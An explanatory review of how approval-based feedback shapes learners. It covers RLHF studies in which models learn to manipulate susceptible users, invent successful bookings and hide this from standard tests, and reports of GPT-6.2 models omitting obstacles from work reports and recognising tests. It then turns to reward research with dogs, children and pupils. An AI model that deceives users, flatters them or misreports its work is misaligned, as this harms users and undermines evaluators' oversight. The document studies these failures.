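Not everyone seeking help would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated therapy users "gameable", or likely to reward such encouragement. Background information implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give appropriate advice to the rest. The result also held when the background information did not describe the gameable users as gullible.

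To see why so small a minority is enough, suppose 20 of 1,000 users approve only of harmful encouragement and the other 980 approve only of sound advice. A model that treats everyone alike does best by giving sound advice, which gets 980 approvals, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can get all 1,000 by giving harmful encouragement only to the 20. The other 980 never see the harmful replies, so their disapproval doesn't discourage the model from giving them.

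Targeting also makes the harm hard to find. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on existing tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and the scores often barely changed. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The test prompts lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

#### Attempts to prevent it

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

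They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, regardless of what the simulated user had clicked. This often helped. In the booking conversations, it could stop the model from inventing successful bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in bad weather. The filter was worse at recognising this subtler tactic. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter recognised most of the harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

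Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL stands for reinforcement learning). They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, so these passages do not prove that the model intended to manipulate users.

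#### What the simulations leave open

Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o-mini supplied the feedback instead of real users, and the researchers wrote the prompts that made some simulated users reward harm. They acknowledge that the advice conversations were unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such users, but not how many people behave like them. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are far smaller than leading commercial systems.

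Williams and colleagues cite the human study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with real people. That support is now weaker because the critique Carroll later co-wrote found that text was missing from Wen's reading experiment. The targeting result does not depend on Wen's work, but it still needs to be tested with real feedback.

### Do people prefer sycophantic advice?

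*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react to sycophantic advice. The version that *Science* published in 2026 reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. It also reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

Some participants read about a conflict in which an online community had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, and imagined themselves in it. They then read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. Others discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to respond in one of these two ways.

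After sycophantic replies, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict, for instance by apologising. In the 2025 preprint's live conversations, conviction was about 25% higher and willingness to repair about 10% lower than with the non-sycophantic model. Participants also rated the sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. A developer choosing between the two models on these ratings would have picked the sycophantic one.

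The sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrowed participants' attention to their own side, although this part of the analysis was exploratory. If so, part of the problem was what the replies left out, which is hard for a reader to notice.

The effects appeared across a broad population, and the researchers conclude that anyone can be susceptible. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, the model had to identify an unusual minority. If most people slightly prefer agreement, training can make a model agree more without targeting anyone.

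But the evidence of harm is less certain than the evidence of preference. Participants reported their intentions, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. The researchers could check the written conflicts against the community's verdict, but they heard only one side of the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. The experiments also compared models whose behaviour was already fixed, so they show what users would reward, not what a model would learn from the reward.

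### Ranking models by users' votes

Users' approval also influences which finished models developers release and promote. Chatbot Arena, whose votes the previous section examined as preference data, ranks models publicly. Users vote between two models' answers before the site reveals the models' names, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons, ignoring ties.

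*Chatbot Arena* (2024), by the Arena's creators, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, compares users' votes with those of experts who had checked the replies against outside sources. The experts agreed with users 72% to 83% of the time and with one another 79% to 90% of the time. The paper attributes most of the gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The votes therefore carry information about quality, but careful checking would change some of them.

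#### Style

Users' votes also reward presentation. *Does style matter?*, a 2024 analysis by the Arena, added differences in length and formatting to the formula that predicts each vote. The adjusted score estimates how often a model would win if both replies had the same length and number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The Arena later made the adjusted ranking its default.

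The adjustment is imperfect because a longer reply may contain a necessary step or a useful example, and the formula can treat some of that value as style. It also does not remove any preference for a confident tone or for agreement, and it cannot correct votes for wrong answers, since the Arena has no answer key for most prompts.

#### Selective submission

A developer can also test many versions privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the Arena before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, and the Arena's operators disputed several of their claims.

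Selection of this kind can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical models each receive a score whose random error has a standard deviation of about ten points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes after release would remove this inflation, but not an advantage that came from choosing the version whose style voters liked most.

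In April 2025, Meta advertised the second-place Arena ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had "optimized for conversationality". The version it released for download ranked 32nd when the Arena added it. The Arena's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to voters. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons and changed their rules to require more reproducible submissions. The gap in rank shows that tuning can win votes. Without a test of correctness, it does not show that the experimental version made more errors.

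### Unreported obstacles in 2026

AI agents now do long tasks that users often judge by a final report, so an agent can appear to have succeeded by leaving out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

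*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that the models were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Mowshowitz is less reassured by the similar scores on the other tests and expects such tests to become more misleading over time. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes it harder to infer from the tests how often it omits obstacles in ordinary use.

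Like the false booking reports in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the omissions would lead the user to think the work had gone better than it had. But nobody has shown that approval training caused them. A reward based on checkable results could have the same effect if it credited finished tasks but not honest accounts of failure, and the models could also have learned to leave out problems from example answers. Researchers could look for the cause by retraining a model with a reward for reporting obstacles and seeing whether the omissions decline.

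## Experiments on how people give and interpret approval

RLHF trains a model to maximise approval, whatever the evaluator meant by it. A person can also treat approval as a message about which action is right. A toddler who gets a sweet for using the toilet might conclude that the toilet is a good source of sweets, or that their parents want them to use it. Both conclusions lead to the same behaviour until the sweets stop or the child finds an easier way to get them.

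### Why a message suits teaching

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that evaluative feedback works best when the learner reads it as a message. Evaluative feedback is reward, punishment, praise or blame meant to change someone's behaviour. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a pupil, Allen, for writing in short, clear sentences. Allen doesn't like such sentences at first. After he graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing clearly because he now finds it satisfying. If he had only wanted praise, he would have stopped, just as an animal stops using a path that no longer leads to food.

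Allen may have taken the praise as a sign that clear writing would help him get something he already wanted, such as readers who understand him. Or he may have adopted his mentor's taste and come to value clear writing for itself. Either way, he benefits from the mentor's experience without having to repeat it, and he can apply the lesson to work the mentor never sees.

The argument is theoretical, and habit could also explain why someone like Allen keeps writing clearly. To find out how people use approval, researchers need a task in which good incentives and good messages look different.

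### The dog that never reaches the house

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) designed such a task in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of garden tiles. The teacher wants it to reach the house at the top right by walking up twice and then right twice, avoiding the four flowerbed tiles.

They describe two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising learner values each step by the feedback it brings now and later:

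value of a step = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

Here f₀ is the feedback for this step, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback for later steps, assuming the dog then acts as profitably as it can. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts.

An action-signalling learner instead asks which behaviour the teacher has in mind:

P(target behaviour | feedback so far) ∝ P(target behaviour) × P(feedback so far | target behaviour)

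The learner starts with a belief about what the teacher wants and favours the behaviours that would best explain the feedback. It then takes the step most likely to be right.

Suppose the teacher gives a biscuit, worth 1 point, for each of the four correct steps and ignores any step back along the path. The dog earns 4 points by walking straight to the house, but 5 points by going back and forth for ten steps without ever arriving. This back-and-forth movement is a positive reward cycle, a series of steps that returns the learner to where it began and gives it more reward than punishment.

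A maximiser that values later feedback can even turn back on the last tile before the house. If γ is 0.9, entering the house from that tile earns 1 point and ends the walk, while stepping back and forth is worth 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.7 points. Scolding the dog for each backward step, a penalty of half a point, would not change its choice, but a shock with a penalty of a full point would. The teacher could also solve the problem by giving biscuits only at the house.

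The same biscuits don't mislead an action-signalling dog, which treats each one as evidence that a step was right. Suppose the dog starts with even odds that a certain step is right, and expects biscuits for 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. One biscuit raises its confidence to 90%, and a second raises it to almost 99%. The dog gains nothing by going back for a third, so it walks on.

### How people taught the dog

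Ho, Cushman and colleagues recruited people online to act as teachers. In the first experiments, each teacher saw 24 dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The later experiments used a single learner over several "game days".

| Experiment | Teachers analysed | Learner | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
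| 1a | 39 | 24 dogs, one step each | 36 teachers created a positive reward cycle |
| 1b | 80 | The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 created one |
| 2a | 37 | A dog that improved whatever the feedback, over 8 days | A six-step loop still earned 0.67 points on the last day |
| 2b | 41 | The same, over 13 days | By day 12 the loop earned 0.19 points, too close to zero to tell apart |
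| 3a, 3b, 3c | 180 each | Programs that learned from the feedback, shown as dogs or a child | Teachers consistently taught the whole task only to action-signalling learners |

Most teachers in the first experiment should have been able to see that their feedback rewarded going in circles. The researchers counted a loop through the flowerbeds only if the teacher had separately said that a dog would prefer that mix of rewards and punishments to getting nothing. The six-step loop in the table, which goes up the path and back through the flowerbeds, earned an average of 1.20 points in the first experiment.

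Only 15 of the 39 teachers labelled steps as right or wrong, though. Another 16 judged the tile rather than the step, rewarding the dog for walking on the path in either direction. That also creates cycles, but it doesn't tell the dog which way to go. Neither theory had predicted this pattern. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people set poor incentives than that they signal whether each action is correct.

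In the second set of experiments, teachers gave smaller rewards for the early steps as the dog improved, but they still rewarded those steps after seven perfect days. By then, the one loop the researchers tested no longer earned the dog a net reward. The researchers note that other loops may have remained, and that a teacher trying to remove such loops could have done so much sooner.

In the third set of experiments, teachers could see the consequences of their feedback. Each person taught one of six learning programs for ten days. Four of the programs maximised reward in different ways, and two inferred the target behaviour. Teachers got all six to stay on the path, but the maximisers often collected rewards along it without going into the house. The better a program was at maximising, the less likely it was to learn the task. Simulated teachers who used well-designed incentives taught the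 task to all six programs, so it was possible to learn.

The teachers did not adapt. They rewarded the maximisers' intermediate steps at least as much as those of the other learners, and in one experiment they gave slightly more reward to the programs that were best at exploiting them. The same thing happened when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

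A teacher may create a cycle without trying to send a message. Ho, Cushman and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such cycles by mistake. A teacher may have meant to set incentives and not understood why the dog paced up and down. The results therefore show more clearly which learners can use ordinary human feedback than what the teachers intended. The teachers also knew that the dogs and the child were virtual, and nobody has yet shown that real parents create cycles that their children exploit.

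### What punishment and praise convey

If punishment works by sending a message, it does not have to be harmful. Sarin, Ho and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments, reported in *Punishment* (2020) and published in full as *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*. People expected a harmless punishment that communicated disapproval to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred it. They readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected an offender to learn more when that message was easier to infer. These findings are about people's expectations, so they don't show whether harmless punishments change an offender's behaviour as well as harmful ones do.

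Observers also take the punisher's motives into account. In *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) asked 358 people to read about authorities in invented societies who punished unfamiliar acts, such as "daxing", by taking away the offender's possessions. When readers were told that the authority cared about justice, they took the punishment as a sign that the act was wrong, and a harsher punishment as a sign that it was worse. They inferred much less from the same punishment when told that the authority didn't care much about acting fairly. If readers already knew that the act was harmless, the punishment mainly changed their opinion of the authority, whom they judged less just and more biased.

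According to *Praise Is for Actions That Are Neither Expected nor Required*, people who don't know the norms of a situation infer from moral praise that the act is fairly uncommon and that nobody is obliged to do it. Someone who praises a colleague for reporting a mistake may unintentionally suggest that most people don't report theirs.

### Machines that read feedback as a comment on an action

Computer scientists found the same mismatch when people trained machines. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues recount that machines that maximised their trainers' rewards often unlearned what they had first been taught or picked up habits that the trainers failed to notice. Two well-known alternatives, TAMER and COACH, use a different interpretation of human feedback.

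Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, short for "training an agent manually via evaluative reinforcement", in 2009. It assumes that the trainer has a target behaviour in mind and has already considered the long-term consequences of each action, according to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021). The program predicts the trainer's feedback for each possible action and takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up the feedback it could collect later.

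Ignoring future feedback protects TAMER from the biscuit cycle. It would predict 1 point for each step forward and none for a step back, so it would walk into the house. But if a teacher rewarded every step along the path, in either direction, it would not favour going forward. Another drawback, which Ho, Cushman and colleagues mention, is that ignoring future feedback prevents the program from usefully generalising what it has learned to later actions.

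COACH, or "convergent actor-critic by humans", starts from a different observation. People judge an action partly by how good the learner already is, so they may praise a beginner for something they would ignore in an expert. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) therefore treats feedback as an estimate of what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

advantage = value of this action − value of the learner's usual behaviour

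Suppose a robot's usual behaviour is worth 2 points and it tries an action worth 3. The advantage is 1, so the trainer praises the action. Once the robot always takes that action, its usual behaviour is also worth 3 and the advantage falls to zero, so the trainer stops praising it. A reward-maximising learner could treat the silence as a sign that the action had become worthless. COACH makes an action more likely after praise and less likely after criticism, and changes nothing when the trainer gives no feedback. The teachers in the 2019 dog experiments also gave smaller rewards as the dog improved, though they did not reduce them to zero.

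*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports that a trainer used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to navigate and to follow. Later researchers extended both COACH and TAMER to deep neural networks. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Deep TAMER could learn tasks directly from screen pixels after short sessions of human feedback.

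*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) used a simulation to show that what a trainer means by feedback can affect how well a program learns. It compared TAMER, a variant of COACH and an ordinary reward-maximising program on a grid of 100 squares, using feedback that represented an action's immediate reward, its correctness or its advantage. The COACH variant and the ordinary program learned the task with all three types. TAMER did badly with immediate rewards because it relies on the trainer to think ahead. It also had trouble with advantage feedback, although it coped well in other experiments. Unlike the human teachers in the dog experiments, the simulated trainers followed each scheme consistently.

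*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which introduced Deep COACH, describes the RLHF method of Christiano and colleagues as TAMER-inspired because it also trains a model to predict human judgments. But Christiano's robots then maximised the predicted reward over a whole sequence of actions, so they could still learn to repeat a behaviour just because its predicted reward was too high.

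### Approval that continues after the teacher leaves

A maximiser that learns to supply the missing approval itself can also behave like the pupil who goes on writing clearly. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) simulated a learner that moved around a small grid with obstacles. A caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached a green square. The learner lost 0.045 points for each step forward, so without the caregiver it had no reason to move.

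After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the square. A second learner had used the caregiver's rewards to train an internal reward model. With this model now supplying its rewards, the second learner kept reaching the square as often as a learner whose caregiver had stayed. After practising with one obstacle, it also used its internal rewards to improve on grids with five, where it did about as well as a learner that still received the caregiver's rewards.

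In this simulation, the learner continued the behavior after praise ended, although it had only copied the caregiver's pattern of rewards. Continuing therefore doesn't prove that a learner has understood a message.

The learner's internal reward model can also be wrong. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the faulty model scored highly. Gao and colleagues saw the same divergence between reward and performance in language models. In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, each doubling of the caregiver's feedback cut the internal model's prediction error roughly tenfold.

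A learner that copies a caregiver's approval perfectly may still misunderstand what the approval was for. In another simulation, the caregiver rewarded the learner when a second player reached a goal, which required the learner to move a boulder out of the way. The learner kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner note that a caregiver might more naturally give the reward as soon as the boulder was out of the way. Their learner would then have concluded that moving boulders was the goal. To avoid this, it would have to work out whether the caregiver approved of an action for itself or as a means to something else, which again requires interpreting approval as a message.

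### When the teacher is wrong

A learner that interprets approval as a message can still be wrong. It uses the action-signalling formula to infer what the teacher wants, and the teacher may be mistaken. If the evaluators of the simulated robot hand had trained it with COACH, their approval would still have taught it to fake a grasp.

A learner can allow for this by considering how much the teacher knows. Suppose two methods seem equally likely to the learner to be right, and there is a 20% chance that the teacher has a false belief about which one is. If the teacher praises one method, the learner should be 80% confident that it is right. If the teacher praises it ten more times, the learner should still be 80% confident, since the same false belief would produce the same praise each time. A learner who counted every remark as independent evidence would soon become almost certain.

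*Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* points out that a learner who gets positive feedback for the best action no longer needs to explore. For the same reason, praise for a worse action can stop the learner from looking for a better one.

#### Children and adults discount indiscriminate praise

Even young children give less weight to praise from someone who praises everything. Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, showed people videos of two teachers, each judging three good and three bad tracings of shapes by a child. One teacher called only the good tracings great, and the other called all six great. In the terms used for AI evaluators, the selective teacher's false positive rate was zero and the overpraiser's was 100%.

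Each teacher then praised one new tracing that the participants could not see. When asked which of the two was better, 87.2% of 86 adults chose the one the selective teacher had praised. So did 72.5% of 40 children aged four and five, who judged their own tracings. The children might have simply valued rare praise more. To test this, the researchers replaced the overpraiser with a teacher who praised only the three bad tracings. Of 23 four-year-olds, 73.9% still trusted the teacher who had praised the good ones.

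The children did not need to understand why someone would overpraise. When the researchers asked which teacher was trying to be nice, 93% of the adults named the overpraiser, but the children's answers were close to chance.

The participants did need a way to check the teachers. They could detect the overpraiser's errors because they could see that three of the tracings were bad. Asaba and colleagues cite earlier studies in which children could not see the work, and even school-age children tended to believe a positive opinion when several other people had given negative ones. A teacher's record on easy cases may also be a poor guide to harder ones. Someone who reliably spots a crooked line may still miss a flaw in an argument, and a pupil who also misses the flaw has no reason to doubt the praise.

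#### Learning from a source known to be unreliable

Adults don't fully discount a source even when they know how often it lies. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases* (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, 2026), people chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one that paid out 75% of the time and one that paid out 25%. They never saw the true result. One of three computer agents told them whether they had won, and the researchers had told them in advance how honest each agent was. One agent always told the truth, another did so 75% of the time and the third 50%. Participants' bonuses depended on their true winnings.

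Someone who knew the payout rates would expect the always-honest agent to report a win three times as often when the chosen machine was the better one as when it was the worse one. The ratio is 1.67 for the two-star agent and 1 for the one-star agent, so the one-star agent's reports don't help identify the better machine.

Participants learned more from the more credible agents. In the larger of two experiments, with 204 people, feedback from the always-honest agent had nearly three times as much influence on whether they repeated a choice as feedback from the two-star agent. But they also learned from the one-star agent, which they should have ignored because it told the truth only half the time. The researchers had not explained that such feedback is no better than guessing, so some participants may not have realised it. The smaller experiment, with 104 people, did not clearly show this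 error.

In both experiments, participants gave more weight to reported wins than to reported losses. Relative to how much they learned from an agent overall, this bias toward good news was greater for the less credible agents. The agents reported the results of bets and did not judge anyone's work, but if people treat praise the same way, an unreliable evaluator's compliments will influence them more than its criticisms.

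## Feedback from parents, teachers and students

Children learning to talk make thousands of grammatical mistakes and give up nearly all of them within a few years. Their parents often answer with "yes", "that's right" or "no", so approval seems a likely reason. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon tested this idea on recordings of three American children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, talking with their parents.

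### What parents approve of

Brown and Hanlon listed the exchanges in which a parent showed approval with words like "That's right" or "Very good", or disapproval with words like "That's wrong" or "No". They then compared the grammar of the sentences parents approved with the grammar of those they rejected, and found no sign that approval depended on grammar.

The mothers' approval depended on whether the child had said something true. Adam's mother answered, "No, he does not", when he said in a grammatically correct sentence that Walt Disney comes on Tuesday, while Eve's mother said, "That's right", when Eve said of her, "He a girl", despite the grammatical errors.

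These parents checked facts but let grammatical errors pass, so their approval could not have taught a child which sentences were well formed. Brown and two other colleagues, Courtney Cazden and Ursula Bellugi, had already noted that such training should produce truthful adults with poor grammar, but the usual adult is "highly grammatical but not notably truthful".

Brown and Hanlon examined parents' replies to children's questions and negative sentences, and found that parents were no more likely to misunderstand the faulty ones. Such misunderstandings could have penalized errors by keeping children from getting what they wanted.

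Other researchers confirmed the finding about approval. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, studied 40 mothers and their children aged two to five. Demetras, Post and Snow (1986), in *Feedback to first language learners*, studied four mothers talking to their two-year-olds at home. The researchers classified each reply twice, first for any explicit approval or correction and then for its role in the conversation. The table gives the share of the mothers' immediate replies in each class, and the last three columns add up to 100%.

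| Child | Explicit approval | Explicit correction | Repeated the child's words | Asked for clarification | Moved on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 14% | 5% | 25.2% | 25.2% | 49.6% |
| Amy | 10% | 5% | 20.0% | 35.8% | 44.2% |
| Ben | 19% | 0% | 29.8% | 26.3% | 43.9% |
| Jim | 14% | 3% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 65.6% |

Explicit approval was somewhat more likely after faulty utterances than after well-formed ones, and explicit correction was at least as likely after well-formed utterances as after faulty ones. All of this feedback concerned meaning or truth, except one mother's approval of her child for saying "please".

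The other replies did depend on the form of what the child said. All four mothers usually moved on after a well-formed utterance, and three of them most often asked for clarification after a faulty one. Demetras and colleagues suggest that a child who wants something will notice when a question delays the conversation, and may take the delay as a sign that something was wrong.

But the delay doesn't show what was wrong. When Ben said "hat", his mother asked, "She has a hat on?" She might have been unsure of the word, its role in the sentence or what Ben wanted. Six judges tried to identify the kind of error that had prompted each such reply, and could do so reliably only for mispronunciations. A two-year-old would presumably find it harder. The researchers also counted mispronounced words and unfinished sentences as faulty, so their results are not only about grammar.

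### Showing the child the right form

A parent who tried to teach grammar through approval alone would face the same difficulty. Seedhouse (2010) points out in *How Research Methodologies Influence Findings* that a child who hears "no" cannot tell whether the problem is the facts, word choice, pronunciation, grammar or manners. The child will normally assume it is the facts, because conversations are mostly about facts.

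Parents can avoid this by repeating the child's sentence in its correct form, which linguists call a recast or reformulation. In an example from *Conversation et Reformulation dans l'Acquisition du Langage*, a two-year-old French child says that a lorry has "neus", meaning *pneus*, or tyres. The mother replies, "Yes, it has *pneus*, *pneus*," and the child says "*pneus*". Her "yes" approves the true claim, and the rest of her reply corrects the pronunciation. A researcher who counted only "yes" and "no" would record that she had approved an error.

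Adults often restate young children's errors in correct form. In *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (2003), Michelle Chouinard and Eve Clark followed three children learning English and two learning French between the ages of two and four. Adults restated 40 to 60% of the errors the children made before the age of three and a half, whether the errors were in pronunciation, word form, vocabulary or grammar. They restated faulty utterances more often than they repeated correct ones.

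The children also seemed to notice the corrections. They sometimes repeated the corrected part or acknowledged it with a "yeah", and they objected when the adult had misunderstood them. Chouinard and Clark argue that a child can recognise a correction because the adult's sentence has the same intended meaning as the child's but a different form. The difference also shows the child where the error was.

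Seedhouse checked Brown's recordings for corrections that the original search would have missed. He examined two of the 110 hours recorded with Adam, from when Adam was three years and four months old. In one exchange, Adam asked, "did he took his pencil sharpener?" His mother repeated the question with "take", and a few turns later Adam asked, "did he take it?" Seedhouse found five clear cases and one unclear case in which an adult changed the grammar of something Adam had said and Adam then used the changed form. In another 11 cases, an adult supplied the right form but Adam did not visibly take it up. The adults did not correct the vast majority of his ungrammatical sentences.

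This shows that the original method could overlook corrections, but it is weak evidence that Adam learned from them. Children often alternate between right and wrong forms for months, so a right form soon after a correction may be a coincidence. In one of the exchanges that Seedhouse counts as clear, Adam picked up a missing "it" and immediately asked, "where it went?" A better test would compare how often Adam used the right form after restatements and after other replies.

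#### Could a child learn from such replies?

The psychologist Gary Marcus criticized this research in *Negative evidence in language acquisition* (1993). Parents give the same kinds of reply to faulty and correct sentences, but at different rates. Marcus calls this "noisy feedback" and calculates that a child would have to repeat the same sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably certain that it was ungrammatical.

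A simplified example shows why the number is so large. Suppose a parent asks for clarification after 35% of a child's faulty sentences and 20% of the correct ones. If the child has no idea whether a sentence is correct, one such question raises the chance that it is faulty only from 50% to 64%. To tell faulty sentences from correct ones 95% of the time, the child would have to say each sentence about 90 times and keep track of the parent's replies.

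Marcus also objects that no type of reply is given to all children, at all ages, for all types of error. Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues found that mothers were more likely to repeat ungrammatical sentences than grammatical ones, but only with two-year-olds. Some of the patterns may also come from how researchers define the replies. Parents nearly always speak grammatically, so they will rarely repeat an ungrammatical sentence exactly, whether or not they mean to correct anyone. Demetras and colleagues found that exact repetitions followed well-formed utterances more often than faulty ones, as this objection would predict.

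The figure of 85 repetitions is weaker evidence against learning from restatements. It is based on the assumptions that a reply only hints at whether a sentence was right or wrong, and that the child judges each sentence separately. But a child who says "I eated the food" and hears "I ate the food" gets the right form in a single reply, and a child who learns general patterns can combine evidence from many sentences.

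Marcus answers that the parent's sentence shows only that "ate" is English. It does not rule out "eated", because a verb can have two past-tense forms, such as "dreamed" and "dreamt". The child would also have to recognise the parent's sentence as a correction.

Matthew Saxton, another psychologist, proposed that children do recognise a correction when the right form immediately follows their own wrong one, because the contrast suggests that one should replace the other. He tested this in an experiment with irregular past tenses. According to Seedhouse, children were far more willing to reproduce the correct form when an adult used it straight after their error than when they just heard it in conversation. A follow-up in 1998 suggested that the effect could last for some time.

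Saxton's results make it likely that children can use restatements, but they may not depend on them. Marcus concludes that children must have internal means of unlearning their errors, since some get little feedback of any particular kind. A child who expects to hear "mouses" but keeps hearing "mice" may learn from the surprise, even if nobody is responding to a mistake. Explicit approval has little role in any of these explanations of how children learn grammar.

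### Praise, correction and explanation in school

In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 comparisons, from 131 papers, between learners who got feedback and similar learners who didn't. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, which means that the average person who got feedback did better than about 66% of those who didn't.

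But in 38% of the comparisons, the people who received feedback did worse. Some of these results must be due to chance, since the comparisons were small, with about 39 observations each. But if feedback always had a true effect of 0.41, only about one comparison in ten would be negative by chance. So feedback probably did harm in some of these settings.

The effect of feedback varied with its content. Feedback that included the correct solution had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.25 for feedback that didn't. Feedback that included praise averaged 0.09, compared with 0.34 for feedback without praise. Kluger and DeNisi suggest that feedback works less well when it draws attention away from the task and toward the self. A pupil who hears "you're so clever" may think about being clever instead of about fractions. Praise may also help less because it contains no information about what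 to do next.

Benedikt Wisniewski, Klaus Zierer and John Hattie published a larger analysis in 2020, *The Power of Feedback Revisited*. It covered 435 studies, 994 effects and more than 61,000 learners. The average effect was 0.48, and 17% of the effects were negative. They sorted the feedback by how much information it contained:

| Type of feedback | Average effect (standard deviations) | Share of the comparison group that the average recipient outperformed |
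|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 0.24 | 59% |
| Corrective: whether the work is right, sometimes with the right answer | 0.46 | 68% |
| High-information: also how to do the task and, in some cases, how to monitor one's own work | 0.99 | 84% |

Rewards and punishments still helped on average, so approval alone can help. But high-information feedback helped about four times as much.

#### Objections to the averages

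An average over such different studies can be hard to interpret. Kluger and DeNisi's collection includes schoolwork as well as laboratory tasks such as memory tests and reaction times. Wisniewski and colleagues concluded that feedback is not a single, consistent treatment. Some of the studies they used compared feedback with no feedback, while others compared it with a simpler kind of feedback.

Effect sizes are also hard to compare because they are measured in standard deviations, so the same help can look more effective when pupils are more alike. If feedback raises marks by five points, the effect size is 0.5 in a mixed class whose marks have a standard deviation of ten, and 1.0 in a selective class whose marks have a standard deviation of five. Journals also tend to publish striking results, which can inflate the average effect.

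These problems affect the comparison between praise and explanation too. Nobody randomly assigned the studies to use one or the other, so studies of high-information feedback may also have had more motivated teachers, easier skills or tests that matched the feedback more closely. So the figure of 0.99 is not a reliable estimate of what a teacher would gain by replacing praise with explanation.

An earlier experiment by the psychologist Ruth Butler avoids this problem by comparing several kinds of feedback within one study. In 1987 she gave 200 pupils in the fifth and sixth grades a series of creative-thinking tasks, and each pupil then received individual comments, grades, standard praise or no feedback. Pupils who received comments later performed best and were most interested in the tasks. Grades and praise led pupils to think more about how their ability compared with that of others. This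 supports the pattern in the pooled results, though only for one age group and one kind of task.

Most research on feedback uses evaluators who know the right answer. It shows that good feedback helps more when it explains the error, but provides little evidence about feedback from a teacher who is wrong. Explaining a mistaken correction in detail could well do more harm than wrongly marking an answer as correct, because the pupil would also learn the faulty reasoning.

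### When students judge their teachers

Universities routinely ask students to rate their courses, and many use the ratings to decide whom to promote. These students are still learning the subject. They know whether a lecture was clear to them, but they may not know what it left out or how much of it they will remember.

#### Feeling and measured learning

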